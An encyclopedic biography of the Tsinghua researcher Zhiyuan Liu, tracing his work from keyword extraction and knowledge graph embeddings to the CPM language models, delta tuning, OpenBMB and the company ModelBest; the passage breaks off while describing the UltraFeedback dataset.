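# Zhiyuan Liu: Tsinghua language researcher and co-founder of ModelBest

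## Education, university posts and honours

Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. He co-founded ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that makes models small enough to run on a phone or in a car, and is its chief scientist. In August 2026, Liu, Li Dahai and the other co-founders wrote to staff to mark the company's fourth anniversary, as 智东西's *李大海、刘知远等联创发全员信* (2026) reported.

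Liu works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that tries to get programs to handle language as people write and speak it. The field includes translation, search, summarising and question answering. Chinese text poses an extra difficulty because it has no spaces between words, and a program has to work out where one word ends before it can do much else.

Tsinghua's natural language processing group, THUNLP, dates back to the 1970s. Changning Huang was its first leader, and its early work was on processing Chinese text, according to the website of WantWords, a reverse dictionary that the group runs. The website lists Maosong Sun as the current principal investigator and Professor Yang Liu and Associate Professor Zhiyuan Liu as the other faculty members. labindex's *Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远)*, a third-party directory entry, lists Zhiyuan Liu as co-leader of the group with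 Sun. "Faculty member" is the safer term because the group's own description lists only Sun as principal investigator, although Zhiyuan Liu and Sun direct some projects together, including WantWords.

Sun was also Liu's doctoral supervisor. According to Academia Europaea's *Maosong Sun*, Sun has worked in the field for more than thirty years, on Chinese word segmentation, keyword extraction, machine translation and a program that composes classical Chinese poetry. Liu came to Sun's group from the same department. Alibris' *Zhiyuan Liu*, an author's note for a book, lists a bachelor's degree in 2006 and a doctorate in 2011, both from Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology. Tsinghua University's *People* (2013), the group's list of staff and alumni, dates the doctorate from 2006 to July 2011 and gives the thesis title as *Research on Keyword Extraction Using Document Topical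 Structure*.

### The doctoral work: finding a document's keywords

Liu worked on methods for finding a document's keywords automatically without labelled examples. Journal articles usually come with a few keywords chosen by their authors, but most web pages have none, so libraries and search engines that need them have to extract them by program. Such a program can be trained on documents that people have already labelled, but labelling is slow and the web keeps changing.

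The best-known method of this kind was TextRank, which Rada Mihalcea and Paul Tarau published in 2004. It applies PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to the words of a single document. The program links words that occur near each other, and a word scores highly if other high-scoring words link to it. This procedure doesn't ensure that the top-ranked words cover the whole document. In *Clustering to Find Exemplar Terms for Keyphrase Extraction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2009) gave the example of an article that describes Beijing's location, atmosphere and culture. Good keywords should touch on all three, but a ranking by importance may well return words about only one.

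Their first remedy was to sort the document's words into clusters of related meaning, so that "temperature", "cold" and "winter" would be grouped together. The program then kept every noun phrase that contained the most central word of a cluster. On 500 abstracts of scientific papers, the best version reached an F-measure of 0.457, against 0.362 for TextRank. (The F-measure combines precision, the share of extracted phrases that human annotators also chose, with recall, the share of the annotators' phrases that the program found.) But this version used two clusters for every three candidate words, so a cluster held only 1.5 words on average. When Liu and colleagues ran it on the abstract of their own paper, the output included stray single words such as "document". It also missed "clustering technique", because the part-of-speech software had mislabelled "clustering" as a verb.

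A year later, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2010) published a method closer to the thesis title. In *Automatic Keyphrase Extraction via Topic Decomposition*, they kept the PageRank idea but ran it once for each topic, and called the result Topical PageRank.

The method first requires a set of topics, which the researchers identified using latent Dirichlet allocation. This statistical technique treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and infers both from which words appear together. They trained the model on about 2.1 million Wikipedia articles. The trained model gives the probability of a topic given a word, $pr(z|w)$, and the share of each topic in a new document, $pr(z|d)$.

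Next the program builds a graph of the document's nouns and adjectives. It slides a window of, say, ten words along the text and at each position draws a link from the first word to the others in the window. Links that recur gain weight. The score of word $w_i$ for topic $z$ is then

$$R_z(w_i) = \lambda \sum_{j:\,w_j \to w_i} \frac{e(w_j, w_i)}{O(w_j)}\, R_z(w_j) + (1-\lambda)\, p_z(w_i)$$

Here $e(w_j, w_i)$ is the weight of the link from $w_j$ to $w_i$, and $O(w_j)$ is the total weight of all links from $w_j$. The first term is the score a word receives from its neighbours. The second term, $p_z(w_i)$, is a bonus for words that belong to the topic; in ordinary PageRank every word gets the same bonus. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Since each score depends on the others, the program repeats the calculation until the scores settle or it has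 run 100 rounds.

For example, suppose a word receives 0.05 from its neighbours whatever the topic, and its bonus is 0.20 for the topic "Palestine" and 0.01 for the topic "terrorism". With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the value that worked best, the word scores 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.155 for "Palestine" and 0.022 for "terrorism".

The program then collects candidate phrases, each consisting of one or more nouns with any adjectives in front, and adds up the scores of the words in each phrase. Finally it weights the totals by how much of the document each topic takes up:

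$$R(p) = \sum_{z} R_z(p) \times pr(z|d)$$

If the document is 60 per cent about Palestine and 40 per cent about terrorism, the word above contributes 0.6 × 0.155 + 0.4 × 0.022, or about 0.10. A bland word with a bonus of 0.05 on both topics would contribute only 0.05. Long phrases tend to score higher because their scores are sums.

Liu and colleagues got better results when they set the bonus to $pr(z|w)$, which is high for a word that points to one topic in particular, than when they used the word's frequency within a topic. Common words are frequent in every topic, so word frequency would put them at the top each time. On 308 news articles, the F-measure was 0.312 with $pr(z|w)$ and 0.283 with word frequency.

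Ordinary PageRank scored 0.267 on the same articles, and a baseline that used topics without the word graph scored 0.286. In one example, a news story about Yasser Arafat accusing the United States of threatening to kill officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), seven of Topical PageRank's ten phrases matched the annotators' choices, compared with three for PageRank and five for a method based on word counts. The word-count list was full of phrases containing "PLO", which appears about sixteen times in the story, and had none about the Israeli side.

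These scores are modest in absolute terms, partly because people also disagree about keywords, so no program could match every annotator. The 2010 method, Topical PageRank, did not always beat the older clustering method. On 2,000 abstracts its F-measure was 0.242, while Liu and colleagues reported 0.382 for clustering on the same collection. The comparison is loose because Topical PageRank returned only five phrases per abstract, while the annotators had chosen nearly ten on average. On the longer news articles, the clustering method fell to 0.216, well below Topical PageRank.

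The other weakness was that the program has to run PageRank once per topic for each document, which means a thousand runs at the setting Liu and colleagues preferred. In *Salience Rank*, Teneva and Cheng (2017) altered the method to need only one run per document, and obtained keyphrases that were as good or better on standard test collections.

### Posts at Tsinghua

After his doctorate, Liu stayed at Tsinghua as a postdoctoral fellow. He joined the department in 2013 as an assistant researcher, a junior research rank, according to an old entry in its staff directory (*Zhiyuan Liu*, Tsinghua University).

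The dates of Liu's later promotions are less certain. labindex puts the associate professorship in 2018 and the full professorship in 2025. The first date is plausible, since THUNLP's list of people includes graduations up to January 2018 and still has Liu as an assistant researcher. However, the list is dated December 2013, and Liu's rank may be out of date. Liu was a tenured associate professor by the time of an undated course application to 致理书院 (Zhili College, part of Tsinghua).

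The date of Liu's promotion to full professor is uncertain. Tsinghua University still called him an associate professor in a news item on 14 August 2025. In June 2026 the business daily 每日经济新闻 called him a professor in *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a report on a Beijing AI conference. If both sources gave his rank correctly, he was promoted between those dates, and 2025 is correct only if the promotion came after mid-August.

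| Period | Post at Tsinghua | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Postdoctoral fellow | Tsinghua University's list of THUNLP alumni; the end date follows from the next post |
| From 2013 | Assistant researcher | Tsinghua University's staff directory |
| From about 2018 | Associate professor, later with tenure | labindex for the year; 致理书院 for the tenure |
| From 2025 or the first half of 2026 | Professor | labindex for 2025; 每日经济新闻 for the title by June 2026 |

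### Honours

Most of Liu's honours appear in a biography that Tsinghua University last updated on 30 June 2023. It gives few years, so for several honours we know only that he received them by that date.

| Honour | Awarding body | Year | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent Doctoral Dissertation | Tsinghua University | 2011 or later | Doctoral thesis |
| Excellent Doctoral Dissertation | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2011 or later | Doctoral thesis |
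| Outstanding Post-Doctoral Fellow | Tsinghua University | By June 2023 | Postdoctoral work |
| Innovators Under 35, China list | MIT Technology Review | 2018 | Joining language learned from data with stored knowledge |
| Young Scientist | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | By June 2023 | Selection as a young researcher |
| Natural science prize, first class | Ministry of Education | By June 2023 | Joint research, as second contributor |
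| Qian Weichang prize, first class | Chinese Information Processing Society of China | By June 2023 | Joint work on Chinese information processing, as second contributor |
| Hanwang Youth Innovation Award | Chinese Information Processing Society of China | By June 2023 | Innovation by a young researcher |
| Highly cited Chinese researchers | Elsevier | 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Citations |
| Profile as a young master teacher (青年教学名师) | Tsinghua University | 2025 | Teaching |

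"Second contributor" means that Liu was listed second among the people who shared each prize.

The year of the Innovators Under 35 list comes from labindex. MIT Technology Review's *Zhiyuan Liu* attributes the award to a framework that combines embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with knowledge graphs, which store facts in a structured form. The award thus recognises the research that followed the doctorate more than the keyword methods. Liu told the magazine that too few researchers in China devoted themselves to the field, and added, "I hope more young students can join in".

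Citations to Liu's work have grown quickly. Tsinghua University counted more than 33,000 in June 2023, and labindex has since listed about 84,900. Counts of his papers need some care because his name is common. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is titled *Zhiyuan Liu 0001*. It lists twelve other researchers with the same name and includes a specific warning against confusing him with one at the National University of Singapore. Even so, the entry contains several papers on molecules and proteins that are probably by the Singapore researcher, judging by their subject and co-authors.

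### Teaching

In an August 2025 item on Liu as a young master teacher, Tsinghua University described his courses as a long-term experiment in AI education. According to the university, Liu believes that a degree should teach students to pose and solve problems, as well as passing on knowledge, and encourage their interest in what nobody yet knows.

In his course application to 致理书院, Liu proposed a four-week summer course for ten students on large models and their uses in other sciences. Students would need programming and basic university mathematics, and some machine learning would help. The first week would have 32 hours of lectures on the theory of pre-trained models, which are neural networks that first learn from large amounts of text and are then adapted to particular tasks. The remaining three weeks would have 72 hours of practice.

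Teaching assistants first take the students through a set programming task on the computing platform. The students then form teams across disciplines and spend two weeks on a research question, which they may choose themselves. A senior doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow mentors them. Liu suggested research questions in biomedicine and chemistry. Each team writes a report, and Liu planned to encourage those with original results to release their code or publish a paper.

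## Research on knowledge graphs, 2013–2019

When Liu became an assistant researcher in 2013, most programs that processed language learned from text alone. Such a program computes an embedding, or list of numbers, for each word from a large collection of documents, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Facts were stored separately in knowledge graphs, as triples of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Beijing, capital of, China). Freebase, a public graph built largely by volunteers, had about 1.2 billion triples on more than 80 million entities in 2013, according to *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013).

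A language program computes with numbers, so it can't use a list of symbols directly. Knowledge graphs also had large gaps, because nobody had entered most of the world's facts. Liu's group worked on both problems by giving embeddings to entities and relations too. A language program can take these embeddings as input, and simple arithmetic on them can suggest missing triples. MIT Technology Review later put Liu on its innovators list for this work.

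### TransE and the problem of two books

The group started from TransE, the method that Bordes and colleagues published in 2013 and in which Liu had no part. TransE treats a relation as a movement from one point to another. If the triple $(h, r, t)$ is true, then adding the relation's numbers to the head's should land near the tail:

$$h + r \approx t$$

To train the embeddings, the program makes a false triple from a true one by replacing its head or tail with a random entity. It then adjusts the embeddings until $h + r$ is closer to $t$ in the true triple than in the false one by a set margin.

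This works well for countries and capitals, where each head has one tail. But suppose that an author with the embedding (1, 1) wrote two books, and that the embedding of "wrote" is (2, 0). The sum is (3, 1), so both triples fit perfectly only if both books are at (3, 1). The program will then predict the same genre and publisher for both, because their embeddings are identical. If the books are at (3, 0) and (3, 2) instead, each triple is off by 1.

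In Bordes and colleagues' own tests, the program was weak on relations with many tails per head. It ranked the correct tail among its top ten guesses only 19.7 per cent of the time, against 43.7 per cent for one-to-one relations.

### TransR

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*, proposed a remedy called TransR. Yankai Lin, the first author, was one of Liu's students. (The fourth author, Yang Liu, worked at Samsung and is not the Tsinghua professor of that name.)

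TransR gives each relation a space of its own. A matrix $M_r$, which the program learns for each relation, projects the head and the tail into that space, and only there does the program add the relation:

$$h_r = hM_r, \qquad t_r = tM_r, \qquad f_r(h,t) = \lVert h_r + r - t_r \rVert^2$$

A low value of $f_r$ means that the triple is probably true. In the example, the books can stay at (3, 0) and (3, 2). Let the matrix for "wrote" keep the first number of each embedding and drop the second. The author becomes 1, both books become 3, and with "wrote" set to 2 both triples fit exactly. The matrix for "genre" can keep the second number instead, where the books differ. (The real embeddings had 50 numbers for this kind of data, and both methods also restrict their length, which the example ignores.)

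Entities that are far apart in the general entity space can also be close together in the space of a particular relation. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018), a review of the field, gives Beijing and London as a possible example.

Before TransR, TransH (2014) had already given an entity a different position for each relation by flattening the space along one direction per relation, which is enough to solve the two-book example. TransR is more flexible because its matrix can combine and rescale all the numbers in an entity's position.

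The main test used FB15K, a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. The program trained on 483,142 triples. For each of 59,071 new triples, with the head or tail removed, it then ranked every entity as a candidate for the missing one. Hits@10 is the share of cases in which the right entity ranked in the top ten. Lin and colleagues removed any other correct answers from the ranking before scoring, so that another book by the same author, for example, wouldn't count as a mistake.

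| Hits@10 on FB15K (%) | TransE | TransH | TransR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations | 47.1 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| One-to-one relations, finding the tail | 43.7 | 65.5 | 79.2 |
| One head with many tails, finding the tail | 19.7 | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| Many heads with one tail, finding the tail | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.4 |

On the two-book case, in the third row, TransR nearly doubled TransE's score but did slightly worse than TransH. Its largest gain over TransE was on one-to-one relations, where the problem doesn't directly arise, so the two-book argument explains only part of the improvement. TransR may have gained there because TransE gives each entity a single position for all its relations, so entities crowded together by one relation are harder to tell apart under the others.

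The comparison also overstates TransR's advantage over TransE. Lin and colleagues copied the TransE scores from the 2013 paper instead of rerunning the method. The group later tested both methods as part of OpenSKL, its umbrella project for knowledge software, using FB15K237, a newer dataset that leaves out many relations that repeat or reverse others. TransE scored 47.6 per cent and TransR 51.1, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 21.6 in the TransR paper. The best method in that test, a version of the 2019 method RotatE, reached 52.2. TransE did as well on the newer dataset as it had on the easier FB15K, so its 2013 score was probably too low.

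TransR also had many parameters and was slow to train. Its 50-by-50 matrices for 1,345 relations contained about 3.4 million numbers, while all of TransE needed 0.81 million on the same data. Training took about three hours, compared with five minutes for TransE and thirty for TransH. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) explains that a successor, TransD, reduced these demands by building each matrix from two vectors.

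Lin and colleagues extended the method with a variant called CTransR. A relation such as "contains" can link continents to countries, but also countries to universities. CTransR sorts the pairs into groups and learns a separate relation embedding for each group. This raised the score on FB15K from 68.7 to 70.2 per cent.

### Extracting facts from noisy text

TransR can only infer new triples from those already in the graph. To add facts from newspapers or web pages, a program has to recognise when a sentence expresses a relation, which requires labelled examples. In 2009, Mike Mintz and others had found a way to produce these labels automatically. If the graph lists Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft, their program labels every sentence that mentions both as an example of "founder". Many of these labels are wrong. For example, a sentence linking Gates's turn to philanthropy with Microsoft's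 antitrust troubles contains both names but doesn't state who founded the company.

An earlier method dealt with this by keeping only the most promising sentence for each pair of entities. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Relation Extraction with Selective Attention over Instances*, kept all the sentences and gave them different weights. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector $x_i$. The program then computes a score $e_i$ for how well the sentence matches the relation in question, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

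$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The program predicts the relation from the weighted sum $s$. If two sentences score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the poor match contributes little. In one test case, the tenor Ernst Haefliger was born and died in Davos. For the relation "place of birth", the program gave the highest weight to the sentence about his birth and the lowest to the one about his death.

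The researchers trained the program on *New York Times* articles from 2005 and 2006 and tested it on articles from 2007. They used Freebase to measure the precision of its 100, 200 and 300 highest-confidence predictions, then averaged the three scores. For pairs of entities that occurred in several sentences, weighting the sentences gave an average precision of 72.2 per cent, compared with 68.7 for picking one sentence and 67.6 for a plain average of all sentences.

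That is a modest gain, and nearly three quarters of the entity pairs in the test data occurred in only one sentence, whose weight is always 1. Weighting could still help with these pairs by improving training. When the researchers used one random sentence per pair at test time, the weighted method scored 67.8 per cent, against 65.0 for the single-sentence method. The absolute figures may be too low, because true facts missing from Freebase counted as errors.

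### ERNIE

By 2019 the standard tool was BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, argued that BERT lacked facts about the things a text mentions. Their example is a sentence about Bob Dylan writing "Blowin' in the Wind" and *Chronicles: Volume One*. A program that doesn't know the first is a song and the second a book has trouble working out that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author, because both works appear only as things he wrote.

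ERNIE supplies this knowledge as entity embeddings. Software first finds the names in a text and links them to entries in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The researchers had computed embeddings for about 5 million of these entries from 24 million triples. They used TransE rather than the group's own TransR, perhaps because TransR takes longer to train and the graph had more than 300 times as many entities as FB15K.

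The model's lower six layers process words as BERT does. In the upper six, each layer combines the vector $w$ of a word with the vector $e$ of the entity linked to it:

$$h = \sigma(W_t w + W_e e + b)$$

The model learns the numbers in $W_t$, $W_e$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. The layer then uses $h$ to compute a new vector for the word and another for the entity. For a word with no linked entity, the layer leaves out the term $W_e e$.

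Training used BERT's own tasks and added one more. The program hid 15 per cent of the links between words and entities, and the model had to choose the right entity from those in the passage. In another 5 per cent of cases, the program substituted a random entity so that the model would learn to cope with linking errors.

ERNIE achieved an F-measure of 88.3 per cent on FewRel, a test of recognising relations in sentences, against 84.9 for BERT. Zhang and colleagues had removed the facts behind the test from the graph so that ERNIE could not look up the answers. The score fell to 85.8 without the entity embeddings and to 85.6 without the extra training task, so most of the gain required both. ERNIE improved on BERT by about 2 points on two other tests, one of recognising relations and one of classifying entities. On GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, it did about as well as BERT,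 with small gains on some tasks and small losses on others.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, published a different model called ERNIE the same spring. In *ERNIE*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) hid whole names and phrases during training instead of single pieces of text, so that the model had to learn more about them from context. Baidu's model gets its knowledge from this method, while the Tsinghua model takes in embeddings from a graph. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested their model on five Chinese tasks. Zhang and colleagues said the shared name was a coincidence, since their paper was due on 4 March and Baidu released its code on 16 March.

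### Software, a textbook and the students

The group published code for most of these methods. THUNLP's software list from March 2018 includes dozens of packages, among them the keyword methods from Liu's doctoral years. Weibo Keywords, a microblog application with more than 3.5 million registered users, used those methods. The list also describes the laboratory as headed by Sun and Liu, which supports the directory entry that calls them co-leaders.

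Three packages became widely used:

- THULAC splits Chinese text into words and labels their parts of speech. According to THUNLP's *THULAC Java*, the group trained it on about 58 million characters of hand-labelled text, and it reached an F-measure of 97.3 per cent for splitting words on a standard test.
- OpenKE computes knowledge graph embeddings with TransE, TransR and other methods. Han, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *OpenKE*, also released ready-made embeddings of large graphs, which saved users the training.
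- OpenNE does the same for networks such as papers that cite one another. Its main method from the group, TADW, uses the text attached to each point in the network as well as the links. On a network of 2,708 papers, OpenSKL reports that TADW assigned 78 per cent to the right subject, against 71 per cent for a method that used links alone.

MIT Technology Review credited the group's packages with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users mark projects they like.

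Liu, Lin and Sun also wrote a textbook, *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which teaches embeddings as a common method for both language and stored knowledge. Its explanation of TransR follows the 2015 paper, including the projection matrix and the grouping of entity pairs in CTransR.

Much of this work came from students, including Lin. Ruobing Xie led a 2016 paper that added written descriptions of entities to their embeddings. Xu Han was first author of the OpenKE paper and shared first authorship of the ERNIE paper with Zhengyan Zhang. According to 杨 (2018), in *网络表示学习领域(NRL/NE)必读论文汇总*, Cunchao Tu and Yuan Yao released OpenNE in early 2018 with a reading list of 69 papers. As of 2025, the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists Lin, Han and Xie among Liu's co-authors.

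### What large models replaced

Large language models have made ERNIE's design unnecessary for most purposes. Their training text mentions Dylan's songs and books so often that the models can distinguish the two without a graph, and a user can prompt them to list the relations in a passage without training a separate program. Development of OpenKE has also slowed. Ecosyste.ms' record of the project's activity, *An Open-Source Package for Knowledge Embedding (KE)*, showed about 3,900 stars in March 2025 but no change to the code since January 2024.

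Models still need outside facts when their training text is out of date or lacks a company's private documents. The usual method now is to search for relevant documents and add their text to the model's input, which requires no entity embeddings. Liu, Han and Sun co-wrote *RAGEval*, a 2025 paper on how to test such systems. Knowledge graph embeddings kept a smaller role. Knowledge-Plugin, one of the group's later tools, feeds TransR embeddings into BERT without retraining it, which according to OpenSKL improves question answering by up to 8 per cent.

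Liu's work moved to large models soon after ERNIE, beginning with the Chinese CPM series. By June 2023, Liu's Tsinghua University biography listed natural language processing and large-scale pre-trained models as research interests, but not knowledge graphs.

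## Large Chinese models and the founding of OpenBMB and ModelBest, 2020–2023

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could often do a new task after reading a few examples in its input, whereas BERT and ERNIE had needed extra training for each task. GPT-3 was also far larger, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

*CPM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2020) explained why the Tsinghua researchers wanted a Chinese model of this kind. About 93 per cent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and OpenAI had not published the parameters, so nobody else could adapt the model to Chinese. Existing Chinese models were too small to do the same things. Liu and Minlie Huang were the paper's corresponding authors.

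### CPM-1

The first model, now usually called CPM-1, had 2.6 billion parameters, about one sixty-seventh as many as GPT-3. It was trained on roughly 100 gigabytes of text: 40 from encyclopaedias, 39 from web pages, 10 each from stories and news, and 1 from dialogue. Training took two weeks on 64 graphics processors (GPUs).

The group returned here to word segmentation, a subject it had studied before. Earlier Chinese models mostly processed text one character at a time, although a Chinese word usually has several. The researchers first split the text into words, then built a vocabulary of common words and single characters.

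They then tested the model on tasks it had no training for. To classify a news headline, for example, the program put each of four candidate labels into the sentence "This passage is about [label]" and added the headline after it. It chose the label that made the whole text most probable according to the model. They ran the same tests on two smaller versions.

| Correct answers without task training (%) | 109 million parameters | 334 million | 2.6 billion | Random guessing |
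|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news headline | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 25 |
| Type of app from its description | 58.4 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 25 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 37.8 | 37.9 | 44.2 | 33 |
| Missing idiom in a passage | 43.3 | 52.4 | 68.5 | 10 |

Always answering "neutral" in the third test would score 37.4 per cent, so the two smaller models had learned almost nothing useful for that test. The largest model did better on every test, which supported the case for still larger models.

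CPM-1 was poor at answering questions about a passage. On one standard test it gave exactly the right answer 1.3 per cent of the time, or 3.7 per cent with one example in the input, because it tended to write long, repetitive sentences. It could complete some of the triples that the group had previously stored in knowledge graphs. For example, after "America, capital, Washington" and "China, capital, Beijing", it completed "Japan, capital" with "Tokyo". But on most of the ten relations that Zhang and colleagues scored, few of its words matched the right answers, and with two examples it got none of the first presidents right.

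### CPM-2 and WuDao

Both CPM papers list the authors' affiliations as Tsinghua and BAAI, the Beijing AI academy. BAAI's WuDao (悟道) programme set out to build large Chinese models, and according to labindex, Liu led the development of both CPM models as part of it. The second was trained on 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English text from the programme's WuDaoCorpus.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) described two versions of a model in *CPM-2*, one with 11 billion parameters and one with 198 billion. To save computation, they trained the model in stages, first on Chinese text alone, then on a mix with twice as much Chinese as English so that it wouldn't lose its ability in Chinese.

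The researchers built the 198-billion-parameter version as a mixture of experts by copying parts of the trained model several times. Each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a fixed rule sends each piece of text to just one of them, with similar pieces going to the same expert. The model can therefore store much more without doing much more calculation per word. They also wrote InfMoE, a program that moves experts in and out of memory so that such a model can run on a single GPU.

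The researchers compared the 11-billion-parameter version of CPM-2 with Google's mT5-XXL, which has 13 billion parameters, after training both on each task. CPM-2 solved 69.4 per cent of a set of primary-school mathematics problems, against 61.6 for mT5-XXL. It was also better at translating English into Chinese, but slightly worse on one reading test (86.1 against 86.4). On an overall score that sets the smallest mT5 at 100, CPM-2 reached 198 and mT5-XXL 190. One would expect a narrow win, since mT5 divides its capacity among about a hundred languages. PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters, was a closer rival, but its developers had not released its parameters, and the researchers left that comparison for later.

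The CPM line continued as MiniCPM, a series of small models that ModelBest now sells. OpenBMB's recent releases include a MiniCPM model that again uses a mixture of experts. It has 35 billion parameters in total and, judging by its name, about 3 billion active at a time.

### Changing a small part of a large model

Adapting a model of this size to a task by adjusting all its parameters, known as full fine-tuning, produces another complete copy for every task. Zhang and colleagues tried prompt tuning instead, a method from Google. The program adds 100 artificial "words" to the input and adjusts only their embeddings, leaving the model alone. Each embedding in CPM-2 has 4,096 numbers, so the count is

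$$100 \times 4{,}096 = 409{,}600, \qquad \frac{409{,}600}{11{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0037\%$$

The researchers tested eight tasks. Fully fine-tuning a separate model for each means storing 8 × 11 billion = 88 billion numbers. Prompt tuning needs one shared model and eight small sets of embeddings, or 11.003 billion numbers in total. At two bytes per number, storage falls from 176 gigabytes to about 22.

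Prompt tuning lowered scores by about 1 to 2 points on seven of the tasks and by 6 on the eighth, ranking search results. It cut training memory by up to half but needed so many more steps that training took longer overall.

Ning Ding, Yujia Qin and others, with Liu again a corresponding author, compared the main methods of this kind in a 2023 cover article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They called the approach delta tuning, after the mathematical symbol for a change. Tsinghua SIGS's *Hai-Tao Zheng's team makes new progress in large-scale pre-trained language models* summarises their three classes of methods. Some methods add new parameters, as prompt tuning does, while others adjust only a few existing ones. The third class changes many parameters but describes the change with fewer numbers.

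LoRA, which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, belongs to the third class. It leaves a matrix $W$ of the model as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many, and training adjusts only these.

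Ding and the others tested the methods on more than 100 language tasks. The differences between methods shrank sharply as the models grew, so the choice of method matters less for a large model than for a small one. Tsinghua SIGS reports that adjusting less than 0.008 per cent of the parameters could give promising results. For a model the size of CPM-2, that is fewer than 880,000 parameters. The group studied the effect of model size again later that year in Su, Chan and colleagues' *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning* (2023).

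The classification has lasted better than some of the methods. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning for low-resource text classification*, from December 2025, still uses much the same three classes and includes newer methods such as IA3, which only rescales signals inside the network. LoRA has become especially popular. According to *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Photovoltaic Cell Defect Classification*, one reason is that users can merge its changes into the model after training, so the model runs no slower. A later version, QLoRA, also stores the original model at lower precision to save memory.

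### OpenBMB

The group released its delta-tuning software, OpenDelta, through OpenBMB, short for Open Lab for Big Model Base. OpenBMB's early *About Us* statement names BAAI and Tsinghua as the lab's founders and supporters. It lists Liu as manager, with a team that included Ding, Qin, Xu Han and an engineer called Zeng Guoyang (曾国洋). They wanted to make models of more than 10 billion parameters cheaper to train, adapt and run. One of their first tools, BMInf, was for running them.

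By 2024 OpenBMB said it was founded by ModelBest and the Tsinghua group, and did not mention BAAI. The early statement doesn't mention ModelBest, so it probably predates the company, which seems to have taken over BAAI's role as sponsor. LabIndex's *OpenBMB* calls the present arrangement a hybrid of university laboratory and start-up, in which ModelBest supplies resources and OpenBMB releases the group's work. LabIndex also lists Liu as OpenBMB's principal investigator.

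OpenBMB has published models, the tools to run them, training data such as Ultra-FineWeb (June 2025), and tests such as InfiniteBench, which measures how well models handle very long inputs.

### ModelBest

ModelBest came out of the same laboratory. Caixin Global's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) dates its formal establishment to August 2022. Liu became chief scientist, and Zeng, a co-author of both CPM papers, became chief technology officer. THUNLP's news page has described ModelBest both as a company the group incubated and as a start-up by its graduates.

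ModelBest's chief executive, Li Dahai (李大海), came from outside the university. Li had joined Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in 2015 and become its chief technology officer three years later. *Model Best's CEO Quits as Tech Chief at Quora-Like Zhihu* (Dou, 2024) reports that Zhihu invested in ModelBest in April 2023 and that Li became ModelBest's chief executive a few months later. Li held both jobs until leaving the Zhihu post in June 2024. Zhihu's annual report of April 2026 still lists Li as a non-executive director.

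杨 (2026) reported in *面壁智能启动IPO* that Zhihu led that first round and that Zhipu AI also took part. Zhipu is itself a Tsinghua offshoot that develops large models. Its founder, the Tsinghua professor Jie Tang, co-authored CPM-1.

智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) calls Li a co-founder, chairman and chief executive. Li took charge about a year after the company began, so "co-founder" here refers more to Li's standing in the company than to being there at the start.

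大象财局's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026) describes Liu as working in academia and business at the same time. It presents this arrangement as an advantage of Tsinghua's AI companies, because professors need not resign and doctoral students can go straight into company projects. It also describes the arrangement as unusual in Chinese technology, where research often takes years to reach a product.

The arrangement also makes it hard to separate the group's research from the company's. Li co-authored two of the group's 2023 papers on agents, ToolLLM and ChatDev. UltraFeedback, which introduced the group's best-known dataset from that year, lists ModelBest as an affiliation for one author.

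### UltraFeedback

A model trained only to imitate text may give convincing but wrong answers. Developers therefore train it further on preference data, which are judgements of which answers are better. In 2023 the large companies had plenty of this data from paid annotators, but the public datasets were small or covered few tasks. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the annotator instead.

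They first collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. The prompts included ordinary requests to chatbots, trick questions with false premises, and questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

For each prompt, the program picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included several sizes of the same model. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style, and if they had all been good or all bad, a program could have learned to reward that style. Each model also received a principle to follow, such as honesty, to vary the answers further.

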